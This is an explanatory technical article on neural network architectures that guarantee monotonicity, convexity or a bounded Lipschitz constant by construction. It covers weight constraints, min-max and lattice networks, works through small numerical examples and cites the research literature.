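# Monotonic, convex and Lipschitz-bounded neural networks with guarantees by construction

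## What does it mean for a neural network to have a property by construction?

The structure of a monotonic, convex or Lipschitz-bounded neural network guarantees that the function it computes obeys a stated mathematical rule, whatever weights it learns in training. In a monotonic network, the output never falls when a chosen input rises. In a convex network, the graph of the output is shaped like a bowl, which may be tilted or have flat parts. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the output cannot change faster than a known rate as the input changes.

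People want these rules for different reasons. A lender may need to be sure that a higher salary, all else equal, never reduces the loan a model approves (an example from Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020, *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*). An engineer who has to find the input that minimizes a model's output would like the model to be convex, because then the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global minimum. A bound on the rate of change limits how much a small change in the input can affect the output. In a great many trained networks, an alteration too small to see on a display can change the predicted class of an image (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

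### Networks and the three properties

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of simple functions, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. The chain alternates between affine layers and activation functions. An affine layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W and adds a second list b, giving Wx + b. The entries of W are the weights and those of b are the biases. Affine layers alone would combine into a single affine layer, so the network applies a nonlinear activation function to each number between them. The usual choice here is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with ReLU activations computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

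The weights and biases are the trainable parameters, and training starts them at random values. Each training step computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on examples with known answers. The step then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats the step thousands of times. An ordinary loss measures errors only at the training examples, so any monotonicity or convexity in the finished network depends on the data and is not guaranteed.

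Write f for the function the network computes. It is monotone in its input xᵢ if

f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, x_d) ≤ f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, x_d) whenever xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′.

If f estimates the price of a house and is non-decreasing in the number of rooms, xᵢ, then adding a room without changing anything else about the house never lowers the estimate. For an input that should lower the estimate as it increases, such as the local crime rate, flipping the input's sign lets us use the same non-decreasing constraint.

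Most applications call for this in some inputs only. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, split the inputs into a group x_α that should be monotone and a remainder x_¬α, and define f as partially monotone if

f(x_α, x_¬α) ≤ f(x_α′, x_¬α) whenever x_α ≤ x_α′ in every component.

University admission is an everyday example of monotonicity. It seems unfair to admit one student over another who has a higher score and is otherwise identical. The other inputs may affect the decision in either direction.

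A function is convex if, for any two inputs x and y and any α between 0 and 1,

f(αx + (1 − α)y) ≤ αf(x) + (1 − α)f(y).

If f is a cost, then a blend of two plans never costs more than the same blend of their two costs. Lastly, f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

where the bars measure length, here ordinary Euclidean length. A road whose gradient nowhere exceeds 10% has this property: over 100 metres on the map it cannot climb more than 10. Every network of affine layers and ReLUs has some finite Lipschitz constant. What an ordinary one lacks, as Brau and colleagues stress, is a constant that anybody knows, let alone a small one.

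A network is monotonic, convex or Lipschitz-bounded by construction when its architecture ensures that the property holds for every setting of the trainable parameters. This doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, a network that outputs 7 for every input is monotonic and convex, and it has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the smallest possible. The architecture limits which functions training can reach, but training still has to find a good one among them.

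### A two-input example

Take the function

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

This is a small but complete neural network. Its first layer has weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), its output layer has weights 1 and −1, and all biases are zero.

The function g is not monotone in x₁. When x₂ = −1 and x₁ increases from −0.5 to 0.5, the first ReLU stays at zero, the second grows from 0.5 to 1.5, and g falls from −0.5 to −1.5. It is also not convex. With x₂ still at −1, g is 0 at x₁ = −2 and −1 at x₁ = 0. If g were convex, its value at the midpoint x₁ = −1 would be at most −0.5, but it is 0.

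Now change the minus between the two ReLUs to a plus:

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Each ReLU of an affine expression is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so h is convex. It is also monotone in x₁, because raising x₁ raises both expressions inside the ReLUs. It is not monotone in x₂. At x₁ = 0 the function is the absolute value of x₂, which falls from 1 to 0 as x₂ goes from −1 to 0. The remaining negative weight, on x₂ in the second ReLU, causes this decrease.

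So far h is one function with one set of weights. To get a property by construction, let the output weights be trainable but write them as squares, a² and b²:

a² ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + b² ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Whatever values gradient descent now gives a and b, the function is convex and monotone in x₁, so neither property needs to be checked after training.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the sizes of the weights, not their signs. The first layer's matrix stretches every vector by exactly √2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The output layer stretches by at most √2, whether its weights are (1, −1) or (1, 1). Multiplying these factors gives a bound of 2 for both g and h. The bound is exact for g, because with x₁ fixed at 2, moving x₂ from −1 to 1 takes g from −2 to 2, a change of 4 over a distance of 2.

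### Why it is enough to look at one layer at a time

The multiplication in the last step is an example of the idea behind nearly every architecture of this kind. A network is a composition of layers, so if each layer preserves the property, the whole network does too, regardless of its depth or weights.

A network is monotonic by construction if all its weights are non-negative and its activation function never decreases. When an input increases, every output of the first layer increases or stays the same. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the network's output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) presents this argument as a formal induction over the layers. Its networks keep the weights non-negative by squaring unconstrained parameters, which the optimizer adjusts.

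Convexity needs more care, since a convex function of a convex function can fail to be convex. For example, squaring and x² − 1 are both convex, but (x² − 1)² is not, because it equals 0 at −1 and at 1 and rises to 1 between them. This happens because squaring is decreasing for negative arguments. A convex function of a convex function is always convex if the outer function is also non-decreasing, a rule that CVX's *The DCP ruleset* lists among the basic facts of convex analysis. ReLU meets this condition, and so does an affine layer with non-negative weights. The first affine layer can have weights of any sign because it acts on the raw inputs, which is why h is convex despite the negative weight inside it.

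Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the network's own constant, because if one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch them by at most L₁L₂. An affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its matrix and ReLU's constant is 1, so a network whose matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. For ordinary networks, Brau and colleagues describe the product bound as typically far too pessimistic. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its layers' norms is √2 × √2 = 2. The product allows for the worst stretch of one layer feeding into the worst stretch of the next, which never happens here.

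### Penalties, constraints and proofs

To get a network with a stated property, one can constrain the architecture, add a penalty to the loss without changing the architecture, or train an ordinary network and then prove that it has the property (post-hoc verification). Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call the penalty approach "soft" monotonicity and the architectural approach "hard".

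A penalty grows when the network breaks the rule. Liu and colleagues use the squared downward slope in each input that should be monotone, averaged over the whole input domain. If that average were exactly zero, the network would be monotone. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) makes the same point about its own penalty. A slope that is wrong at one point is also wrong in a small neighbourhood, so an average that gives some weight to every region will be above zero. But nobody computes that average. Liu and colleagues call its exact value intractable and estimate it from 1,024 random inputs, redrawn as training proceeds. Training also tends to make a penalty small, but the guarantee needs it to be zero. Liu and colleagues found that with the plain version of their penalty, the lowest slope anywhere in the domain always ended up slightly negative, and they had to modify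 the penalty with a small positive constant. Other penalties are computed only at the training examples, and Sartor and colleagues note that these enforce monotonicity only near such data.

Training a network with a penalty and finding no violations on fresh data does not guarantee that the property holds for all inputs, because there are infinitely many inputs and a test set contains only finitely many. For example, the function g is monotone in x₁ when x₂ ≥ 0. If all the data had x₂ ≥ 0, tests that varied x₁ at those points would pass, but g would still violate the rule on half the plane.

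Real networks behave this way too. Sivaraman and colleagues trained the best ordinary ReLU networks they could find on four public datasets. For each test point, they used a solver to search for a counterexample, an input that differed only in the features meant to be monotone and moved the output the wrong way. The solver found counterexamples for 1.4% of test points in an income dataset, where capital gains was the monotone feature, and for 98.9% in a heart-disease dataset, where blood pressure and cholesterol were the monotone features. The heart-disease networks were about 85% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. Retraining on the counterexamples reduced their number on test data by 62% on average. For weekly working hours in the income data, the number fell from 84 to zero, but that result covers only inputs that share their remaining features with a test point.

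Plotting the output against one feature at a time can also miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network with a monotonicity penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending in which they treated 4 of 13 features as monotone. In plots around one person's record, the output rose with each of the four features, as it should. But changing several of the features together produced a violation, which the plots missed because they covered only four lines through a single point.

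An architectural constraint removes the need for such searches. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies one to a type of network that learns a curve, rather than a single weight, for each connection. The network's coefficients pass through an exponential, which together with other sign restrictions makes the network monotonic for all parameter values, both during and after training. The approach also works for properties other than the three treated here. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) build a layer that keeps a network's outputs within given linear limits for every input. However, such constraints reduce the range of functions a network can represent, and Liu and colleagues regard many of the monotone designs as too restrictive or too complicated.

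Post-hoc verification leaves that choice open and checks the property after training. For monotonicity, the verifier looks for the lowest slope anywhere in the input domain, and if that slope is zero or more, the property is proved. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) applies the same approach to electricity grids, where a trained network has to respect voltage, current and generator limits over a continuous range of conditions. Such a proof holds only for one set of weights, so retraining the network requires a new one. The property may also be false, or the search may take too much computation to finish. Liu and colleagues combine verification with a training penalty. They train the network, attempt a proof, and if it fails, strengthen the penalty and repeat.

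### A precedent in safety-critical software

Software engineers have long made a similar trade, giving up some good programs in order to know something about the rest. MISRA C, which began in the car industry and first appeared in 1998, is a subset of the C programming language that, among other things, forbids functions from calling themselves. According to Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, the industrial safety standards for cars, railways and aircraft all require or recommend such subsets. SPARK is a similar subset of Ada. According to AdaCore's *Language Restrictions*, it excludes backward jumps, two names for the same variable and unrestricted pointers, among other things, so that tools can reason about the rest. These subsets make programs easier to analyse, but they prove less than a monotone architecture does, which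 guarantees that the network is monotone, though nothing else about it. Valid SPARK code "may still be incorrect in many ways", according to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, and showing that it cannot crash takes a separate proof. MISRA C allows documented exceptions to many of its rules, and AdaCore's *MISRA C*, which covers the 2025 edition, marks the rule against undefined behaviour as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine compliance in every case.

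A closer relative is CVX, a program for convex optimization that accepts a formula only if its convexity follows from composition rules like those above. CVX's *What is disciplined convex programming?* explains that checking whether a problem follows the rules is straightforward, whereas deciding whether an arbitrary optimization problem is convex is intractable. As with the networks, following the rules proves the property, but a function can have the property even when its written form breaks the rules. For example, √(x² + 1) is convex, but CVX rejects it in that form and accepts it as the length of the vector (x, 1). Similarly, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which is both monotone and convex, but a rule that allows only non-negative weights would exclude it as written. A single layer with weight 1 computes the same function and satisfies the rule.

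## How do weight constraints make a network monotone?

The oldest way to build a monotone network is to forbid negative weights and use an activation function that never decreases. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) traces the technique to Archer and Wang's *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints* (1993), but Archer and Wang's working paper, *The Application of Monotonicity Constraints to the Back Propagation Neural Network Training*, describes a looser rule. The network starts with random weights between 0 and 1, which make it monotone. During training, the algorithm computes a worst-case estimate of the slope in each monotone input and shrinks any update that would push that estimate below zero. Weights may become negative as long as the positive ones outweigh them. Later designs ban negative weights,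 so they don't need this test.

### Keeping the weights non-negative

Gradient descent can push a weight in either direction, so one way to keep it from crossing zero is to compute it from a parameter v that can take any value, for example by squaring v or taking its absolute value. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), training converges better with squares, because the absolute value has a corner at zero. However, the slope of v² is 2v, so a parameter close to zero hardly moves, and one at exactly zero stays there.

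Another option is clipping. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) describes training the weights as usual and, after each update, resetting any negative ones to zero or to random numbers close to zero. A clipped weight can grow again at the next step. The network is guaranteed to be monotone only right after a reset, so training has to end with one. None of these methods slows the finished network, because its weights are fixed numbers once training ends.

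If the output should be monotone in only some inputs, Runje and Shankaranarayana's first layer replaces a weight w with |w| if the output should rise with that input, replaces it with −|w| if the output should fall, and leaves it unchanged if the input is unrestricted. All later layers need non-negative weights, because any hidden value may depend on a monotone input. This also limits how the output can depend on the unrestricted inputs, so a second layout first passes those through an ordinary network and feeds the result into the constrained layers. The output remains monotone in the other inputs, because changing one of them while holding the rest fixed doesn't affect the ordinary network's result.

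The same reasoning works for data that arrive over time. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) passes inputs through a network with non-negative weights and then into running averages, maxima and minima, none of which can fall when one entry rises. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, uses a similar model and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions with dropout, which switches off neurons at random. Tan notes that the model stays monotone under dropout. A penalty in the loss does not guarantee this for each of the thinned-out networks.

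### The convexity trap

Non-negative weights also restrict a ReLU network to convex functions, which is a serious limitation. ReLU and affine layers with non-negative weights both preserve convexity, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

A convex function that has started to rise can never level off, but many monotone relationships do. A lender may offer more to people with higher salaries, up to a maximum loan. The simplest function of this kind is

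c(x) = min(1, max(0, x)),

which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Suppose a convex function f is within ε of c everywhere between 0 and 2. Then f(0) is at most ε and f(2) is at most 1 + ε, so convexity requires f(1) to be at most 0.5 + ε. But f(1) also has to be at least 1 − ε, so ε must be at least 0.25. The straight line 0.25 + x/2 already achieves this error, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights, however large, can do better than a straight line here.

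Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same effect with x³ between −1 and 1, which bends downwards on the left half of the interval and upwards on the right. Widening a constrained ReLU layer from 2 neurons to 32 did not significantly improve the fit. The effect extends to unrestricted inputs that enter at the first layer, because the network is convex whatever the signs of its first-layer weights.

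### Bounded activations

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because it is not convex, sigmoid networks with non-negative weights are not limited to convex functions, and with enough layers they can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region. They are hard to train, though, because the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero (it "saturates"), so the gradients passed back through it are close to zero.

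Non-negative weights make saturation more likely, because a neuron's inputs add up instead of cancelling. For example, 100 inputs of 0.5 with weights of 0.1 sum to 5, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 at zero. With weights of both signs, the sum would usually be much closer to zero. Sartor and colleagues warn that poorly chosen starting weights can saturate the network before training begins. They also point out that a network with bounded activations is itself bounded, so it cannot continue a rising trend beyond the data.

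These difficulties can be exaggerated. In Sartor and colleagues' own comparison, a plain sigmoid network with non-negative weights did about as well as Runje and Shankaranarayana's design on four of five datasets.

### Taking maxima and minima

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, avoids the trap without an S-shaped activation. The first layer computes affine functions with non-negative weights, which Sill calls hyperplanes, and divides them into groups. The network takes the largest value in each group and then the smallest of these group values:

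y = min over groups k of [ max over planes j in group k of (w⁽ᵏʲ⁾ · x − t⁽ᵏʲ⁾) ].

A maximum or minimum never falls when one of its arguments rises, so y is monotone. The maxima bend y upward and the minima bend it downward. For c(x), one group contains the planes x and 0, which give max(0, x), and the other contains only the constant 1. The minimum of the two groups is c(x). Sill writes each weight as eᶻ, which is always positive, so the network can approximate the flat parts of c as closely as we like but never match them exactly.

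A min-max network takes little compute to evaluate and is easy to invert if its weights are positive. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) gives a formula for the value of one input at which the output reaches a target level. Each plane reaches the target at a point found by division. A group reaches it when its first plane does, and the network reaches it when its last group does.

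Training is the weak point of this design, because a single plane determines the output for any one example and only that plane's weights receive a gradient. A plane that determines the output for none of the training examples gets no gradient and will probably never become useful. In *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, Igel (2024) calls these planes silent neurons and counts them in 63 training runs on three simple one-input functions. Of the 36 neurons in each network, an average of 3.7 were active at the start and 2.8 after training, and no trained network had more than 5 active. Igel's attempts to reduce the number of silent neurons with better starting weights failed.

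Igel's solution was to replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

LSE(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)),

and the minimum with the same formula using −β. This function rises with every one of its arguments, so the network is still monotone, but now every plane affects the output at least slightly and receives some gradient. After training, more than 31 of the 36 neurons were active on average. The approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/β, and training adjusts β along with the weights. With β = 10, the smooth version of c gives about 0.07 at x = 0 instead of 0.

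Smoothing adds only one parameter, but it rounds off every corner. Because the weights are exponentials, the output also always rises at least a little. Igel sees smoothness as an advantage in scientific work, such as estimating a tree's wood mass from the area of its crown, where a prediction that rises in steps would be implausible. The smooth network is less suited to a loan with a fixed maximum, where the output should stop rising. Igel's artificial test functions were all smooth, which may have favoured the design. Smoothing also removes the simple inversion formula, so *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* has to search for the input numerically.

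For partial monotonicity, Igel suggests using a separate network to compute the slopes for the monotone inputs from the unrestricted ones, provided that its outputs are positive. An applicant's profession could then change how strongly a higher salary affects the output, but not the direction of the effect.

*Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) uses a different smooth approximation, based on power means. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds more layers, passing each group's maximum through another monotone network before taking the minimum.

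### Mixing activation functions

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the ordinary layered network with non-negative weights, but use three activation functions in each layer. For ReLU, these are

- max(0, x), the ReLU itself, which is convex;
- −max(0, −x), which equals min(0, x) and is concave (bends downwards);
- a bounded function that equals x between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range.

All three activations are non-decreasing, so the network is monotone. A single neuron with the bounded activation r can produce c(x) using only positive weights: c(x) = ½ r(2x − 1) + ½.

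This network has no more parameters than an ordinary one of the same shape and trains in the same way. The version tuned for the COMPAS data had 2,317 parameters, while the min-max network it was compared with had 42,000. Users can also make the output convex by using only the first activation, or concave by using only the second. The disadvantage is that they have to decide in advance how many neurons get each activation. The proof that the design can approximate every continuous monotone function relies entirely on the bounded activation, but in practice Runje and Shankaranarayana found that networks using mostly the two unbounded activations were easier to train and more accurate.

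Sartor and colleagues explain why the unbounded ones can be enough. Within a single hidden layer, they can't produce c(x). The function is flat for negative x, so neither the convex part nor the concave part can be rising there. The concave part can't start rising later, so the convex part has to produce the rise from 0 to 1, and after that it can't stop. With two layers there is no such problem:

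c(x) = 1 + min(0, max(0, x) − 1).

The first layer sets values below 0 to 0, and the second sets values above 1 to 1. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network that alternates these two activations can approximate any monotone function with four layers of weights, so a bounded activation may be unnecessary.

### Negative weights and switching activations

Their next result is more surprising. If all weights are non-positive instead of non-negative, plain ReLU is enough. Each layer with non-positive weights reverses the direction of change, so an even number of layers restores it and the network is monotone. It also escapes the convexity trap, because two sign changes around a ReLU turn it into min(0, x). Four layers, each with weight −1 and bias 1, compute c exactly:

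c(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))).

At x = 2, the values after the three ReLUs are 0, 1 and 0, and the output is 1. At x = −3 they are 4, 0 and 1, and the output is 0.

The weakness is again the starting values. If all biases start at zero and all inputs are positive, every neuron in the first layer receives a negative number and outputs zero. If the inputs are all negative, the second layer outputs zero instead. In both cases no gradient gets through, so the biases need careful initial values.

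Sartor and colleagues' preferred design drops the sign constraint altogether and lets the activation depend on the sign of each weight. A positive weight w multiplies ReLU(x), and a negative one multiplies ReLU(−x). The second product also rises with x, because ReLU(−x) falls as x rises and the negative weight reverses this. For example, −2 ReLU(−x) climbs from −2 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0. In matrix form, with W⁺ holding the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, a layer computes

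W⁺ ReLU(x) + W⁻ ReLU(−x) + b.

Gradient descent can now move every weight freely across zero, which switches that weight between the convex and the concave activation. The usual random starting weights work without adjustment. A simple implementation needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, though Sartor and colleagues noticed no slowdown in the networks they tested. Their theory requires an activation that levels off on at least one side. It is not yet known whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative numbers), can also work.

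### Integrating a positive function

A function is also monotone if its slope is never negative, and it's easy to build a network whose output is always positive, for example by applying an exponential at the end. Wehenkel and Louppe's 2019 design, as Tan describes it, uses such a network as the slope and integrates it. In the simplest form, for a monotone input x and other inputs u,

f(x, u) = b(u) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, u) dt,

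where g is a network with positive output and b is any network. The slope of f in x is g(x, u), so f rises with x whatever the weights of the two networks are. Neither needs any sign constraints or special activations inside, and u can affect the output in any way.

The formula covers only one monotone input. For several, one can add an integral for each, but the sum can't represent interactions between these inputs unless it passes through further monotone layers.

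The integral of a neural network also rarely has a simple formula, so a program usually has to approximate it by evaluating g at many points, and each prediction requires more computation. The approximation can also break the guarantee. For example, the exact integral of g(t) = e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which increases with x. Estimating it from the value of g at the midpoint alone gives x e^(−x/2), which falls from 0.74 at x = 2 to 0.54 at x = 4. Using more points reduces the error, but the positivity of g alone does not ensure that the computed function is monotone.

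### Adding a steep enough slope

The last construction starts with a network g that may rise or fall, but never faster than a known rate λ in any one input. Adding λ times each monotone input cancels any possible fall:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone inputs).

If the slope of g in a monotone input lies between −λ and λ, the slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, developed this design to select particle collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where they wanted a classifier that was both monotone and insensitive to small measurement errors. The bound on g provides both properties, and it holds by construction because training rescales the network's weights. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, say this rescaling takes negligible extra computation. At prediction time,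 the only extra computation is a weighted sum of inputs.

The bound has to use the right measure of distance. Kitouni and colleagues require

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ(|x₁ − y₁| + … + |x_d − y_d|),

where the distance on the right is called the 1-norm. This limits the slope in each input separately. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the squares of all the slopes together could add up to at most λ². The function f would still be monotone, but it would lose flexibility. To make f flat in one input, g would need a slope of −λ there, which uses up the whole allowance. The slope of g in every other input would then be zero, so f would have to rise at exactly λ in each of the other monotone inputs. A loan model could not level off in salary and savings at the same time. With the 1-norm, it can.

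Even with the right norm, g often needs slopes as steep as its bound allows. To get c(x) with λ = ½, g has to be c(x) − x/2, whose slope is always −½ or ½. Near zero, g is |x|/2, and Nolte and colleagues note that ReLU networks with limits on their layers' norms can't reproduce the absolute value at full steepness. They use the GroupSort activation instead, which sorts numbers in small groups and, unlike ReLU, has no flat regions.

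The user also has to choose a large enough λ, because the network can't fit a relationship steeper than 2λ. Igel considers this limit a drawback of the design. Rescaling an input changes the limit for that input alone, which helps when the inputs need different limits.

Kitouni and colleagues also warn about inputs that always move together. Suppose the model should rise with both x₁ and x₂, but x₂ = −x₁ throughout the training data. The two added terms then cancel, and the output can move in either direction along the data. The guarantee still holds, but it only covers changes in one input while the others stay fixed, and no such change occurs in the data. This problem affects every design in this section.

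## How do lattice networks keep a learned look-up table monotone?

A lattice stores values of the function itself instead of weights. It keeps one learned number at each point (called a vertex) of a regular grid over the inputs, and interpolates between them. People used such tables long before machine learning. Old textbooks printed tables of sines, and colour printers still use three- and four-dimensional tables to convert colours. People usually made these tables by fitting some other model and copying its values at the grid points, which ignored the error added by interpolation. Lattice regression (Garcia and Gupta, 2009) chooses the table values that minimise the error after interpolation. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, then showed how to keep the table monotone during training.

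### A table with four values

Take two inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with two grid points each:

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Multilinear interpolation gives each corner more weight the closer the input is to it:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.4x₁(1 − x₂) + 0.3(1 − x₁)x₂ + 0.9x₁x₂.

At the centre all four weights are ¼, so f = 1.7/4 = 0.425.

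To see that f is monotone in x₁, hold x₂ fixed. The slope in x₁ is

(1 − x₂)(0.4 − 0.1) + x₂(0.9 − 0.3),

which is a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.6, the rises along the bottom and top edges of the square. An average of two non-negative numbers can't be negative, so f never falls as x₁ increases. In the same way, the slope in x₂ is an average of 0.2 and 0.5. Four inequalities between neighbouring vertices therefore settle the matter for the infinitely many points of the surface:

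0.1 ≤ 0.4, 0.3 ≤ 0.9, 0.1 ≤ 0.3 and 0.4 ≤ 0.9.

Gupta and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. The converse also holds, because f equals the stored value at each corner, so if one inequality fails, f decreases between those two corners. The inequalities therefore allow every monotone function that the table can represent. Simpler sign rules exclude some of these functions. For example, a rule against negative coefficients would exclude x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the monotone function with corner values of 0, 1, 1 and 1.

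Lattices can also represent non-convex functions. A one-input lattice with values 0, 0, 1 and 1 at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2 reproduces the capped loan curve c(x) exactly over that range.

Simplex interpolation is a faster alternative to multilinear interpolation. In two dimensions, it cuts the square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and interpolates linearly within each triangle. The centre lies on the diagonal, so its value is the average of those two corners, (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5, whereas multilinear interpolation gives 0.425. The same four inequalities guarantee monotonicity. With D inputs, simplex interpolation needs only D + 1 of the 2ᴰ corner values, and it finds which ones by sorting the inputs. For 20 inputs, Gupta and colleagues measured 750 nanoseconds per evaluation, compared with about 12 milliseconds for multilinear interpolation.

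### The cost of more inputs

With two grid points per input, D inputs need 2ᴰ values. Each input has 2ᴰ⁻¹ pairs of neighbouring vertices, so a fully monotone lattice has to satisfy D × 2ᴰ⁻¹ inequalities. Ten inputs need 1,024 values and 5,120 inequalities. Twenty inputs need over a million values and over ten million inequalities, which Gupta and colleagues consider close to the practical limit for a single machine. A finer grid needs even more values. With three points per input, ten inputs need 59,049.

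### Bending the inputs first

A lattice can avoid a fine grid if each input first passes through a calibrator, a learned piecewise-linear function of that input alone. Gupta and colleagues fix a few points along the input's range, called keypoints, and learn the calibrator's output at each. In a model that decides whether two listings describe the same business, the learned calibrator for distance was roughly logarithmic. A calibrator is monotone if its outputs never fall from one keypoint to the next. Feeding monotone calibrators into a monotone lattice gives a monotone model.

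Calibrators can make the look-up table much smaller. For a model with five inputs that scores how well an advertisement matches a search query, tuning without calibrators resulted in four grid points per input, or 4⁵ = 1,024 values. With calibrators, the model needed only two grid points per input and was about as accurate with 57 parameters in total.

Calibrators can also handle inputs that aren't numbers by assigning each category, such as a country, a learned position on the grid. They can do the same for a missing entry.

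However, calibrators make training harder. If the inputs to a lattice are fixed, the usual losses are convex in the table values, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Learning the calibrators at the same time removes this advantage, and Gupta and colleagues sometimes found that accuracy was quite sensitive to the step size.

### Adding up small lattices

Calibrators reduce the number of grid points per input, but the table still doubles in size with each added input. Milani Fard, Canini and colleagues (2016), in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, avoid this by summing many small lattices, each using only a few of the inputs. One of their models had 54 inputs. A single lattice would need 2⁵⁴ values, about 18 quadrillion, while their ensemble of 350 six-input lattices needs 350 × 64 = 22,400.

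A weighted sum of lattices is monotone if every lattice is monotone and has a non-negative weight. Unlike the inequalities for a single lattice, this condition is stricter than necessary. If one lattice falls by 0.1 while another rises by 0.3, their sum still rises, but the condition forbids the falling lattice.

Two inputs that never share a lattice can only contribute separately to the sum, so it matters how the inputs are grouped. The simplest option is to group them at random. Milani Fard and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Crystals, which first trains a two-by-two lattice on every pair of inputs and measures its "torsion", the squared difference between the slopes of opposite edges. The table above has a torsion of (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09, while a flat plane has zero. Crystals then searches for groupings that put pairs with high torsion in the same lattice, giving less weight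 to pairs that already share one.

If the small lattices share one set of calibrators, their sum equals a single lattice over all the inputs. Merging them can be useful when the total number of inputs is modest. Milani Fard and colleagues trained 300 lattices, each on nine of 14 inputs, with 153,600 values in total. Merging these into one lattice reduced the total to 16,384 values and cut memory use and evaluation time by a factor of ten. Giving each lattice its own calibrators makes the model more flexible but prevents merging.

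### Stacking the layers

Crystals has to train a lattice for every pair of inputs, which means 1,225 lattices for 50 inputs. The networks in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) instead learn how to combine inputs during training. They contain linear embeddings, which multiply their inputs by a learned matrix, as well as calibrators and ensembles of lattices. A typical network has six layers: calibrators, a linear embedding, calibrators, lattices, calibrators and a final linear embedding.

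To keep such a network partially monotone, the designer has to track which values depend on a monotone input. The linear embedding uses one matrix with non-negative weights for the monotone inputs and a separate, unrestricted matrix for the others. A lattice can combine values that depend on a monotone input with values that don't. If it takes any that do, all later layers must be non-decreasing in its output. The whole network is then monotone in the chosen inputs.

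Stacking lattices may not make a network more flexible. Seungil You and colleagues prove that if lattices with multilinear interpolation feed directly into another lattice and have no inputs in common, the stack is equivalent to a single lattice. The added flexibility comes from the calibrators and linear embeddings between the lattices. With simplex interpolation, stacking can help even without calibrators. A lattice with the value 0 at the all-zeros corner and 1 at every other corner returns the largest of its inputs, and one with 1 at the all-ones corner and 0 at every other corner returns the smallest. Deep lattice networks can therefore imitate min-max networks.

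### Projection during training

Most ways of filling in a lattice's table break the monotonicity inequalities, so the guarantee depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. The same is true when training clips a network's negative weights to zero. A network that squares its weights, by contrast, is monotone for any parameter values.

The standard method is projection. After a gradient step, the program replaces the parameters with the nearest set that satisfies all the inequalities. Suppose a step lowers the 0.4 in the example table to 0.05. The value at (0, 0) is still 0.1, so the output would fall along the bottom edge. In the nearest monotone table, both values become their average, 0.075, and the others stay the same.

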